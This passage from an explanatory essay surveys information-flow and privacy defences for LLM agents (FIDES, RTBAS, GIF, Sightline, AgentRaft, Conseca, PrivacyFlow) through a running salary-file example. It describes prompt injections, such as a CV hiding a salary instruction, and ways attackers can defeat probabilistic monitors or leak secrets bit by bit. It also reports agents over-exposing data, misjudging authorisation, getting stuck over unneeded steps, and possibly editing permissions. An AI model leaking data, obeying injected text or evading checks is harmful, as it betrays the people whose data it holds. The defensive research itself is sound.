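Garby and colleagues show how LLMbda's copied conversations can help with this. In one example, a program explains the format of British postcodes to a model and has it extract postcodes from three addresses. It uses a separate copy of the conversation for each address, so each copy contains the instructions and only one address. Ana's assistant could similarly share her style instructions between its conversations about the budget and the salaries.

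The memory file could work this way too. If each note keeps its own label, the software can load only the notes that the recipient of the current task may read. For an email to Dana, it would leave out Monday's note because Dana may not read it.

The difficulty is choosing the data. If Ana asks for a budget summary for Dana, the software can choose the data from her request. If she asks the assistant to send Dana "whatever she needs about staff costs", the assistant may have to open several files to find the relevant ones. Selecting data doesn't help when the answer requires both the salary and budget files, as with the average salary as a share of the budget.

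### Restricting the form of the answer

FIDES also lets the planner limit what a quarantined model can return, such as a yes-or-no answer or one item from a list. The software enforces the limit while the model generates its output, so an injected instruction can't turn a "yes" into a paragraph. FIDES then records the type of the answer in its label, using an ordering based on how much information each type can carry:

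bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

Costa and colleagues use the example of an agent that checks emails for a meeting request and creates a calendar event if it finds one. The agent first asks the quarantined model whether there is a request. A policy can let the planner act on this answer even though the emails are untrusted, because the sender controls only one bit. The agent then has the quarantined model extract the date and participants, and passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. The one-bit limit applies only to the decision to create an event, so the sender still controls the date and participants.

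Even a one-bit answer can reveal an entire secret if the secret is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether Ben is about to lose his job.

Small answers also add up, as with the 17 questions that can reveal Ben's salary. With 30 yes-or-no answers, there are

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

possible combinations. That is enough to identify any nine-digit number, such as a US Social Security number, because there are only 1,000,000,000 of them. The planner can find the number by asking which half of the remaining range contains it, 30 times in a row. With 29 answers there are only 536,870,912 combinations.

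The type ordering doesn't prevent this, because the join of two Boolean types is still Boolean. A policy that accepts a label because its type is "bool" treats the thirtieth answer like the first. To limit the total, the software would need to add log₂ n bits to a separate counter for every choice from n options, and stop when the counter reaches a fixed budget. The count would also have to carry over between conversations, because otherwise the planner could exceed the budget by spreading its questions across several of them.

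Garby and colleagues also object that nobody can tell from a particular run whether a small value was an intended release or a leak. They prefer a separate, visible instruction in the program for each exception. The FIDES tests don't show how the option performs in practice, because Costa and colleagues left it out after finding that most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

### Regenerating an answer from fewer inputs

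Another group of methods lets the model receive its inputs first, then tries to identify which ones mattered. Costa and colleagues describe one that Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2024. It looks for the messages that influenced a response, then has the model generate a new response from those messages alone. The new response gets only those messages' labels. If the assistant has read both files but writes about office rent, the method can drop `salaries.txt`, and the regenerated text may go to Dana.

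This can be slow, because a simple version may have to try all 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which points this out, estimates that the optimised version needs 16 to 64 additional model calls with 4 to 6 security levels.

The choice of inputs can also leak information. Suppose Ana wants to email Dana one sentence about staff costs. Given only the budget, the model writes "Staff costs are on target." Given both files, it writes the same sentence if Ben earns 80,000 or less, and otherwise warns about a high salary. If the two answers match, the method removes `salaries.txt` from the inputs, and the software allows the email. If they differ, the method keeps the file among the inputs, and the software blocks the email. Dana therefore receives the email only if Ben earns 80,000 or less.

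The sentence she receives contains nothing from the salary file. This is an implicit flow, much like the one through the variable `rich` in CaMeL, because the secret determines the label. To avoid it, the software could choose the inputs using only Ana's request and the file names. Otherwise `pc` would have to include the label of everything the method compared, which would again stop the email to Dana.

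RTBAS makes the selection faster. Either a second language model judges which parts of the conversation the next step needs, or a small neural network predicts this from attention scores. RTBAS masks the other parts so that the agent can't use them, and prompts the user about any call that the labels on the unmasked parts don't permit. On AgentDojo, it stopped every attack that violated the policy, while task completion under attack fell by less than 2%. In tests of accidental leaks, it matched an ideal selection on all but one task.

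Attention scores alone are a rough guide to which inputs a tool call depends on. In one test, the researchers had a small open model read tool calls made by larger models and scored each piece of input from 0 to 1. For inputs that a call depended on, 14% of the scores for GPT-4o and 44% for Claude were below 0.2, as were most of the scores for irrelevant inputs. A cutoff at 0.2 would have discarded many relevant inputs, which is a good reason to train a network on more detailed data.

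Masking makes such errors less dangerous. If RTBAS wrongly discards `salaries.txt`, the summary may lack a figure, but the model can't copy one from the masked file. The choice of inputs can still leak information, because the judge or the network has read the file.

### Measuring influence inside the model

Geometric Information Flow (GIF) measures how strongly each part of the prompt affects the output. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Suppose we add a little random noise U to the embeddings of one part of the prompt. Štorek and colleagues define the flow from that part as I(U; Y), the mutual information between the noise and the model's next token Y. The flow is zero if the token reveals nothing about the noise.

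Computing this exactly would take too long, so they proved an upper bound for small amounts of noise. If the noise has variance τ in each direction, then

I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τM) + o(τ)

The matrix M combines how far the noise moves the model's internal state with how much that movement changes the probabilities of the next token. The last term is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof was checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

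In GIF's main example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the agent to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text, so the software can detect that the applicant's text dominated the decision.

GIF was better at detecting prompt injection than privacy leaks. Štorek and colleagues scored how well it separated runs with a violation from runs without one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over six models, it scored 0.91 and 0.92 on two prompt injection benchmarks but only 0.75 on a benchmark of privacy leaks in web browsing.

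The proof also covers only small changes around a single prompt, so it doesn't cover changing Ben's salary from 90,000 to 60,000. Xu and colleagues proved that a measure based on small changes can be almost zero even when a larger change would reverse the output. This happens when the model is nearly certain of its answer, because slightly altering the input barely changes the probabilities. A one-word decision such as "approved" is a typical case. A strengthened version of GIF scored between 0.63 and 0.75 on the most confident fifth of outputs, measured on the same kind of scale.

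Another approach is to remove an input and check whether the model still assigns its answer a high probability. This fails when the information appears twice. When Xu and colleagues added two copies of a value to the prompt, the accuracy of a test that removed only the original fell from at least 0.93 to between 0.54 and 0.69. Ana would have this problem if `budget.txt` repeated a figure from `salaries.txt`.

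The paper's own tool, Sightline, uses attention instead. It records how much weight each attention head gives each input as the model generates its answer. A head can give a large weight to an input it doesn't use, so Sightline needs a classifier, trained on labelled examples, to turn the weights into a score for each input. If an input's score falls below a threshold, Sightline drops that input's label from the output.

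The researchers set the threshold with a separate collection of calls. They take n groups of calls, choose one input from each that did affect the output, and sort these inputs by score. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

and α is the acceptable miss rate. With 999 groups and α = 1%, k is 10. If the new calls come from the same distribution as the collection, Sightline misses a randomly chosen real flow with a probability of at most 1%.

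At this setting, Sightline missed about 1% of the real flows and removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In a test with an AgentDojo agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real flows, against a target of 5%. None of the 34 tool calls that carried out an attack got past an integrity policy. Sightline's median time per call ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 seconds across models. Like GIF, it can use a small open model to analyse the output of a closed one.

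This is the best result so far for reducing label growth, but the guarantee is an average. If 100 independent calls each contain one real flow and Sightline misses 1% of such flows, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who searches for text that influences the model but scores low, because such text doesn't come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point about any probabilistic check, since an attacker can exploit the other 1% of cases even if the check correctly refuses access 99% of the time.

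A mistake also does more harm here than in RTBAS. Sightline removes a label but leaves the text unchanged, so if the estimate misses a flow, Ben's salary could be sent to Dana with a label that permits it. For salaries, it would be safer to use the estimate to explain to Ana why an email needs approval than to send the email without asking her.

### Assuming a contract for the model

A developer can also assume that a model does what its instructions ask, then verify everything else. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for workflows in which a model performs each step. Each step has preconditions that must hold before it runs and postconditions that should hold afterwards. A language model writes these conditions from the plain-language instructions, and Lean checks that earlier steps provide what each later step needs. For instance, it can detect a step that uses a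 field no earlier step creates.

The proof relies on an assumption called LLMExec. For every step and every starting context that satisfies the preconditions,

there exists an output of the model that satisfies the postconditions

This means only that a step can succeed. Suppose the postcondition for `summarise` is that the summary doesn't mention anybody's pay. LLMExec holds if the model could write such a summary, even if nine out of ten of its summaries mention Ben's salary. A security guarantee would need the postcondition to hold for every output the model might produce.

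Lean4Agent therefore checks the results after a run. Lean or ordinary code can check exact conditions, such as whether the output has a required format. For conditions that exist only in plain language, Lean4Agent uses a language model. Ana's condition about pay is one of these, because a summary can hint at a salary without stating it. Her check would need to run before the email is sent, and the guarantee would be only as reliable as the model performing the check.

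Wang and colleagues tested whether their verification improves results, but not whether it prevents leaks. Workflows that passed it did better on average than workflows that failed it, by 14.80% on 50 hard programming problems and 9.07% on 100 questions about AI papers. So the method finds real mistakes in how steps fit together. For security, its main benefit is that the assumption about the model is written down and can be tested.

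### Testing with paired runs

A tester can check such an assumption by running the model on pairs of inputs that differ only in the secret. For example, Ana could make two copies of `salaries.txt`, with Ben earning 90,000 in one and 60,000 in the other. She would then give the assistant the same request with each copy and compare what Dana receives. This test applies the idea behind noninterference directly and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

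Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two summaries can differ even when the inputs are identical. The test therefore has to compare how often each output occurs. Let P₉₀ and P₆₀ be the probabilities with the two copies. For every set A of things that Dana might observe, there should be no difference between

P₉₀(A) and P₆₀(A)

Garby and colleagues prove a property of this kind for programs in LLMbda, but a test can only estimate it. There are far too many possible emails to compare the probability of each one, so the tester has to choose in advance which features to compare, such as the recipients, the length and whether the email contains a salary. The tester can also train a classifier to predict from the email which copy the assistant read. If it is right much more than half the time on new emails, the emails are leaking information. If it isn't, there may still be a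 leak that a better classifier would detect.

Some differences should never happen by chance, such as a change in the list of recipients for a fixed request. For these, a simple calculation shows how much a clean test proves. If a difference occurs in a fraction r of pairs, the probability of seeing none in n independent pairs is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 300 pairs, this probability falls to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

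So if Ana finds no differences in 300 pairs, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 pairs. Xu and colleagues report a similar bound for Sightline, which they tested by planting unique values in prompts and checking the outputs for copies. Sightline found all 476 copied values across four tests. The smallest test had 100 copied values, so the upper bound on the miss rate for that model is just under 3%.

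Small changes in frequency take many more runs to detect. Suppose the assistant sends Dana a routine update half the time, but the rate rises to 51% when Ben's salary is high. Ana would need about 39,000 runs with each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard test at the 5% significance level.

The result also depends on which secret values Ana compares. If the assistant's output depends only on whether a salary is above 80,000, comparing 90,000 with 85,000 will show nothing, however many times she repeats the test. Xu and colleagues found 84 real flows in which one replacement value left the output unchanged but another changed it. A good test therefore uses many values, including extreme ones and ones on either side of any limit mentioned in the task.

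Even then, the 1% bound applies only to the kinds of request, file and secret Ana sampled. It doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve, since they need just one input that works and can keep trying until they find it. The result also applies only to the model she tested, so she would have to repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model.

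## Who decides which exposures are allowed?

A summary can establish that `send_email` will deliver a text to Dana, but the policy has to determine whether Dana should have it. So far, the policy has relied on the reader sets attached to Ana's files, which somebody has to choose. Even a well-chosen set only determines who may read the data, so a permitted reader can still receive far more than a task requires.

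### Permitted readers who receive too much

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to email an auditor the date and amount of her latest payment. The record has five fields: date, amount, transaction number, card number and security code. The assistant pastes the whole record into the email. If the auditor is permitted to read the record, every label check passes.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, call this data over-exposure. They define the over-exposed data as

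D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

Here D_trans is what the agent sent, D_int is what the user intended to send, D_nec is what the task requires, and D_total is everything the agent retrieved. In Ana's case, D_trans and D_total both contain all five fields, and D_int contains the date and amount. If the task requires nothing else, the other three fields are over-exposed. But the auditor might need the transaction number to find the payment, in which case that number belongs to D_nec and only the card number and security code are over-exposed. The definition is precise, but applying it takes a judgement about what the task requires.

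The researchers found similar cases in two commercial agents. In one, a user asked the email assistant Shortwave to share a workspace ID from a setup email, and Shortwave also sent the access tokens.

To measure how common the problem is, they collected 6,675 tools from an online directory and identified the four most common uses. They then built an agent for each use, with 121 functions in total, and tested them as follows:

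1. AgentRaft compares the functions' input and output types to find pairs in which one function's output could become the other's input. A language model removes pairs that make no sense together, and the rest form a graph.
2. AgentRaft finds every loop-free path from a function that reads user data to one that the researchers count as sending it out. There were 608 of these call chains.
3. A model writes five prompts for each chain. Each prompt requests some fields from invented data and leaves other fields as possible leaks.
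4. The agent, which uses GPT-5.1, carries out the request while AgentRaft records what reaches the last function.
5. Three other models, prompted with principles from privacy law, vote on whether each unrequested field was necessary.

Over-exposure occurred in 347 chains, or 57.07%. A chain counts if any of its five prompts caused a leak, so the share of prompts that caused one is lower, at 38.15%. The paper also reports that, among the prompts that caused a leak, 65.42% of transmitted fields were over-exposed.

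These figures describe four agents, not 6,675 tools, and they depend on how much sensitive data the researchers placed beside the requested fields. The researchers also count functions such as `write_file` and `create_note` as sending data to third parties, although a note that only Ana can open exposes nothing.

The accuracy reported for the majority vote is another reason for caution. In a sample of 263 fields, the individual models were wrong on 21% to 22%, but the vote was wrong on less than 3%. If the models' errors were independent, the vote would be wrong on about 12%. The published result therefore requires the models to make the same mistake much less often than chance would predict, which may not hold on other data. The sample also came only from prompts that involved over-exposure, so it doesn't show how many leaks the vote missed on other prompts.

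### Contextual integrity

AgentRaft treats sending unnecessary data as a violation. Under the best-known theory of privacy in this area, from Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), a flow of personal information is instead proper when it fits the norms of its setting. For example, patients tell doctors about their symptoms but expect the doctors not to tell advertisers.

Nissenbaum's later statement of the theory, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), describes such norms with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information flows, such as with consent, in confidence or as the law requires. One of her examples, that people don't ask coworkers about their salaries, fits Ana's office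 well.

Nissenbaum rejects equating privacy with secrecy or with data minimisation, the principle of sharing no more than necessary. A disclosure can therefore pass one test and fail the other. If auditors normally receive complete records, sending Ana's whole payment record may be unnecessary but proper. Dana might need Ben's salary for a comparison she is writing, but that wouldn't make it proper to send it to her. Dong and colleagues combine the tests by requiring a disclosure to be both appropriate for the recipient and necessary for the task. They note that sharing a postal address may be fine for arranging a delivery but not for a product-support request.

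### How much of this can labels express?

Reader sets express some of the five parameters better than others:

| Parameter | Example | What a reader set can express |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Ana, through her assistant | nothing, so the software has to assume the sender |
| Recipient | Dana | the person, but not the role in which they receive the data |
| Subject | Ben | nothing directly, but Ben's data can have its own label |
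| Information type | salary | nothing directly, but each type can have its own label |
| Transmission principle | in confidence | almost nothing |

The reader list {Ana, Ben} names who may receive Dana's salary but not in what role. If Ben handles pay reviews and is also Dana's friend, he may receive her salary for the review but not for gossip, yet the list permits both.

More expressive rules are possible. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, formalised some aspects of the theory in a logic that can refer to the subject of the information and to past and future actions. A US financial privacy law shows why time matters. As the slides *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* explain, a bank that shares certain customer data with an unaffiliated company must notify the customer, either before or after sharing it. In other words,

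shares at time t ⇒ notifies at some time s, where s ≤ t or s > t

Before the call, software can check whether the bank has already notified the customer. If the bank hasn't, the software has to record an obligation and check later that the bank met it, which a label on the data can't do alone.

A label also doesn't control what recipients do with data once they have it. Nissenbaum has become increasingly persuaded that the theory may need a sixth parameter, covering how data is used. An agent's software could record the permitted use but couldn't enforce it on the auditor's computer.

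The harder problem is where the norms come from. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) points out that the framework by Barth and colleagues takes the norms as an input. Later researchers have surveyed people about short scenarios, and Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) turned people's expectations into rules that software can check. But a survey measures what people accept, which may not be what they should accept. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) warns that neither laws nor users' stated preferences necessarily capture the collective side of privacy.

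Nissenbaum proposes judging the norms themselves by whose interests they serve, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. This can override the subject's wishes, as when doctors report an infectious disease. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, objects that open-ended evaluation would favour companies in court, because they can pay for better arguments about which norms apply. That prediction is about judges, not agents, but a similar concern applies to an agent if the company that profits from a disclosure also writes the norms. Nissenbaum acknowledges that established norms may favour the powerful, and hopes that careful evaluation will expose this.

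### Existing access lists

The easiest way to get a policy is to reuse the permissions people have already set on files, folders and channels. Ana's reader sets could come directly from these permissions. Somebody with authority chose them, and they usually change when a person joins or leaves a team.

People wrote the access lists to control who can open whole files, so the lists allow the auditor to receive the card number and may not mention an outside accountant at all. Using the lists as an outer limit, which other rules narrow for each task, works well against over-exposure. It doesn't help the accountant, who needs an exception that somebody must approve.

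### Developers and hazard analysis

Developers can write one policy for all of an agent's users and test it before release, but they have to write it without knowing what users will ask for. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, compared two fixed policies on 20 office tasks. One blocked every action that changed anything, and the agent completed no tasks. The other allowed everything except deletion, and the agent completed 12.2 tasks on average, but the policy didn't stop it from forwarding emails inappropriately when an email contained instructions to do so. Both policies were deliberately crude, and a careful developer could write better ones.

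In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose a more systematic way to write rules for which exposures are allowed. They adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method engineers use to find hazards in aircraft and other complex systems. In their example, an agent that resolves calendar conflicts finds that a user's treatment for a sexually transmitted disease overlaps with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues.

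The analysis starts with everyone the agent affects, here the user and the other attendees. For each, the developer lists what they value and turns it into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The attendees value timely notice, so a late message is a loss too. The developer then works out which actions could cause each loss, decides which losses are serious enough to prevent, and writes rules that software can check:

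- An email must not contain event details that are private to its recipient, unless the user confirms the disclosure.
- After every change to an event, the agent must email each attendee.

The second rule requires an exposure, and an access list can't require one. Doshi and colleagues therefore divide rules into four groups, for flows that the software always blocks, requires, allows without asking, or allows only after confirmation. They also want every MCP tool to declare its capabilities, how confidential its data is, and how far its output can be trusted.

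The researchers checked a simplified model of the design with Alloy, a tool that searches all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. When the model left out the rules, Alloy found a sequence that leaked private data into an email. When the rules were included, it found no violations, and harmless sequences were still possible. The researchers haven't yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

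A hazard analysis can miss a hazard that nobody thinks of. For example, if the developer lists only the people who attend meetings, the rules may not protect someone a meeting is about. Doshi and colleagues reply that developers should build agents for narrow tasks, because nobody can state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. That is good advice for a calendar agent, but Ana's assistant would lose most of its usefulness.

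### Asking the user

Ana knows things that no developer could, such as that Dana is about to become Ben's manager. This is the argument for asking her at the moment of disclosure. GAAP does this and then stores her answers. *Say Something Else* (2026) finds that people often disagree about what counts as a privacy violation. It concludes that fixed filters won't be enough and that users can't be expected to list everything sensitive in advance.

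Users who are asked to approve too many actions can start approving them without checking, a problem known as approval fatigue. To reduce it, Doshi and colleagues ask the user only about decisions that could lead to an actual loss, and Tsai and Bagdasarian let developers show the user one policy for the whole task before it starts.

Neither remedy addresses whether Ana is the right person to ask. She can decide who sees her own password, but Ben also has an interest in who sees his salary. Nissenbaum notes that consent may have to come from someone other than the person sharing the data, and that consent is only one of many possible conditions on sharing it. A system that accepts Ana's "yes" for everything she can read gives her authority over other people's secrets. Her employer may have given her that authority over salaries, but a friend who emailed her about an illness probably hasn't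 given her authority to share it.

### Policies that a model infers

A language model can write a new policy for every task, which no developer has time to do. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, an isolated model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and some trusted context, such as email addresses and file names. It then writes a rule and a reason for each tool, and ordinary code enforces the rules. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the rules might allow `send_email` only to addresses at the company and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbid `delete_email`.

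The agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. When an email contained instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities, Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a policy is only as good as the model's understanding of the user and of social norms. Neither the model nor SPA's planner sees untrusted data, so both struggle with requests such as "do what my manager's email says". The example rule restricts the recipient and subject of an email but not its body, so it would let the agent send salaries to any colleague in an "urgent" email.

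*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) has the model reason about the information itself. Before acting, the agent plans the task and records the source, subject and purpose of each piece of data. It then simulates what each recipient could infer by combining the message with what they already know. Finally, it carries out the plan, blocks it or asks the user. If a plan is too revealing, the agent tries omitting information, then making it less specific, then masking it, and asks for consent last.

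The researchers also built PrivacyBench, which has 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of people who may know it. The agent has to infer this list from emails, notes and calendar entries, which never mark anything as confidential. The table shows the share of sequences without a detected leak, the average score for completing tasks, and how often PrivacyFlow asked the user.

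| Model | No leak, without → with PrivacyFlow | Task score, without → with | Steps with a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% → 81.7% | 0.846 → 0.759 | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% → 75.1% | 0.970 → 0.942 | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% → 68.8% | 0.964 → 0.909 | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% → 75.3% | 0.922 → 0.766 | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% → 58.8% | 0.892 → 0.780 | 73.2% |
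| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% → 69.8% | 0.902 → 0.716 | 63.4% |

Telling the agent to preserve privacy didn't achieve an improvement this large. On the three models tested with such an instruction, the share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it fell for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Between 18% and 41% of sequences still contained a leak with PrivacyFlow. In about half of 200 sampled failures with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agent included more detail than the task required, such as a street address when the recipient only needed to confirm a postcode. Another 31% came from misjudging what was sensitive or what somebody had authorised. In one case, the agent took a customs broker's broad request for technical specifications as permission to send a secret formula.

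A model reviewed all 292 failed steps for Gemini 3.8 Flash and found that the user's request or the earlier context had arguably authorised the disclosure in 92 of them. Counting those as successes would raise the share of leak-free sequences from 75.1% to 82.4%. Models also wrote the hidden lists and judged the results, so the benchmark partly measures whether one model's judgments about what is proper match another's.

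The agent's questions to the user are also hard to evaluate. GPT-5.4's pass rate rises from 69.9% to 98.2% of sequences if every disclosure the user approved counts as acceptable. Passing also requires a task score of at least 0.5. But GPT-5.4 asked about nearly every step, and the user was simulated by a model that accepted most proposals.

An agent's surroundings can also change what it treats as acceptable. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents became more likely to share sensitive details after seeing other agents do so. People do this too, but a policy shouldn't become looser because another agent was careless.

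Staab and colleagues use the approved plan only as guidance, so the agent can depart from it. They argue that no fixed rule can cover every situation and that strict plans make agents less useful. That is a fair defence of using inference, but not of using it alone. Software could enforce the access list as an outer limit and let the model's judgement narrow it:

permitted recipients = access list ∩ recipients the model considers appropriate

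With this rule, a mistake by the model can block a legitimate email or expose too much to someone on the list, but it can't send Ben's salary to Dana. Only a person with the authority to do so could add a recipient to the list, as with any other declassification.

PrivacyFlow treats an instruction to contact somebody as authority to send the minimum message needed, but not to add facts about other people. If a disclosure about the user is risky but important, PrivacyFlow asks the user. If a disclosure is about somebody else and the risk remains high, PrivacyFlow blocks it, however useful it would be. This might annoy Ana when she is entitled to share the data, so the software would need a way to record that entitlement in advance.

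### Who may authorise a change?

The same sources can supply rules about modifying data, but permission to read a file doesn't include permission to change it, and even an agent allowed to change it can make inappropriate changes. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, whether deleting email is acceptable depends on what the email says, whether the user wants to remove sensitive messages or just clear out junk, and whether the account is personal or belongs to an employer. Ana can reasonably let her assistant delete her own newsletters, but her employer may require her to keep correspondence with suppliers.

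The definition of over-exposure has a natural counterpart here. Let M be the changes an agent made. The excessive changes are

M \ (M_int ∪ M_nec)

where M_int contains the changes the user intended and M_nec those the task required. If Ana asks the assistant to correct one figure in `budget.txt` and it also reformats the file, the reformatting is excessive even though she has permission to do it. Judging necessity too strictly causes trouble as well. In the tests by Tsai and Bagdasarian, both Conseca and the permissive fixed policy sometimes refused steps that weren't strictly required, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary to it, and their simple agent then got stuck.

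Changes can also affect people who never asked for them. The user of the calendar agent may be allowed to move a meeting, but the other attendees then have to rearrange their day. Doshi and colleagues require that each attendee be notified. That is probably enough for a minor meeting, but the policy should require the other attendees' agreement before the agent moves a dismissal hearing or a medical appointment.

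Changes to the policy itself need the strictest control. If the assistant can edit the sharing settings of `salaries.txt`, it can add Dana as a reader and then send her the file, and both the access list and the label check will permit the email. The guard for a tool that changes permissions should require approval from someone with authority over the data, through a channel the agent can't write to. Ana's general request to "get Dana what she needs" shouldn't count as that approval.
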